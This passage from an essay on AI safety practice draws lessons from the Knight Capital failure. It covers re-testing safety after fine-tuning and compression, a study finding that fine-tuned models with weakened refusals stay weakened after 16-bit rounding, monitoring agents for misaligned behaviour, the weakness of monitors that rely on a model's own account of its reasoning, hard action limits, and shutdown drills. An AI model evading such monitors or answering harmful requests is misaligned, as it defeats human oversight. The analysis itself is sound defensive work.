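The practices that would have helped Knight are useful even where deletion is not, and AI companies already follow some of them.

An inventory of disabled abilities would list each ability, how strong it is without restrictions, what restrains it, and which products and customers have access to it. Anthropic's helpful-only tests measure the unrestricted strength of some abilities, and its description of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supplies part of the rest. Together they are the nearest published equivalent, though they cover only abilities that the company thought to test.

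The SEC criticised Knight for having no written protocol on unused code, such as a rule requiring staff to test that code after working on it. For models, the equivalent is to repeat safety tests after each fine-tuning or compression. OpenAI tests Astra against successful prompt attacks from earlier testing periods, and requires an alignment evaluation before employees can use a model internally. OpenAI's overview does not say whether the company repeats these tests each time it compresses a model.

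Testers cannot skip this step by counting how many weights changed. Proud and Fram saved eight models in a 16-bit format after fine-tuning had weakened their refusals. Rounding erased 37 to 41 percent of the fine-tuning's individual weight changes, but the number of harmful requests the models answered, out of 200, changed by no more than eight.

The tests also have to use the configuration that customers will get. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where it receives written safety instructions with every conversation, than when developers used it without them. In September 2026, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

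**Limits that do not depend on the model.** Knight needed to compare the orders entering SMARS with the orders leaving it. OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra can operate tools, such as a web browser, for signs of misaligned behaviour. This is a similar last check, but a weaker one if it relies on what the model writes about its own reasoning. A limit on the number of files an AI agent may delete, or on the money it may spend, would work like a count of shares, because an ordinary program can enforce it whatever the model writes.

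**Practising shutdowns.** Companies can withdraw a hosted model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive. But this was a real suspension of two whole products rather than a rehearsal, and it gives little evidence of how quickly a company could turn off one ability and leave the rest running.

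OpenAI's overview describes no rehearsal of this kind, and there seems to be no public account of one at any other laboratory. A useful drill would switch off one ability for a short, planned period, as Google does with old systems before deleting them. Staff could then measure how long the change took to reach every server and see which customers' software stopped working. They should also test each type of restriction separately, which Cloudflare had not done with its kill switch.
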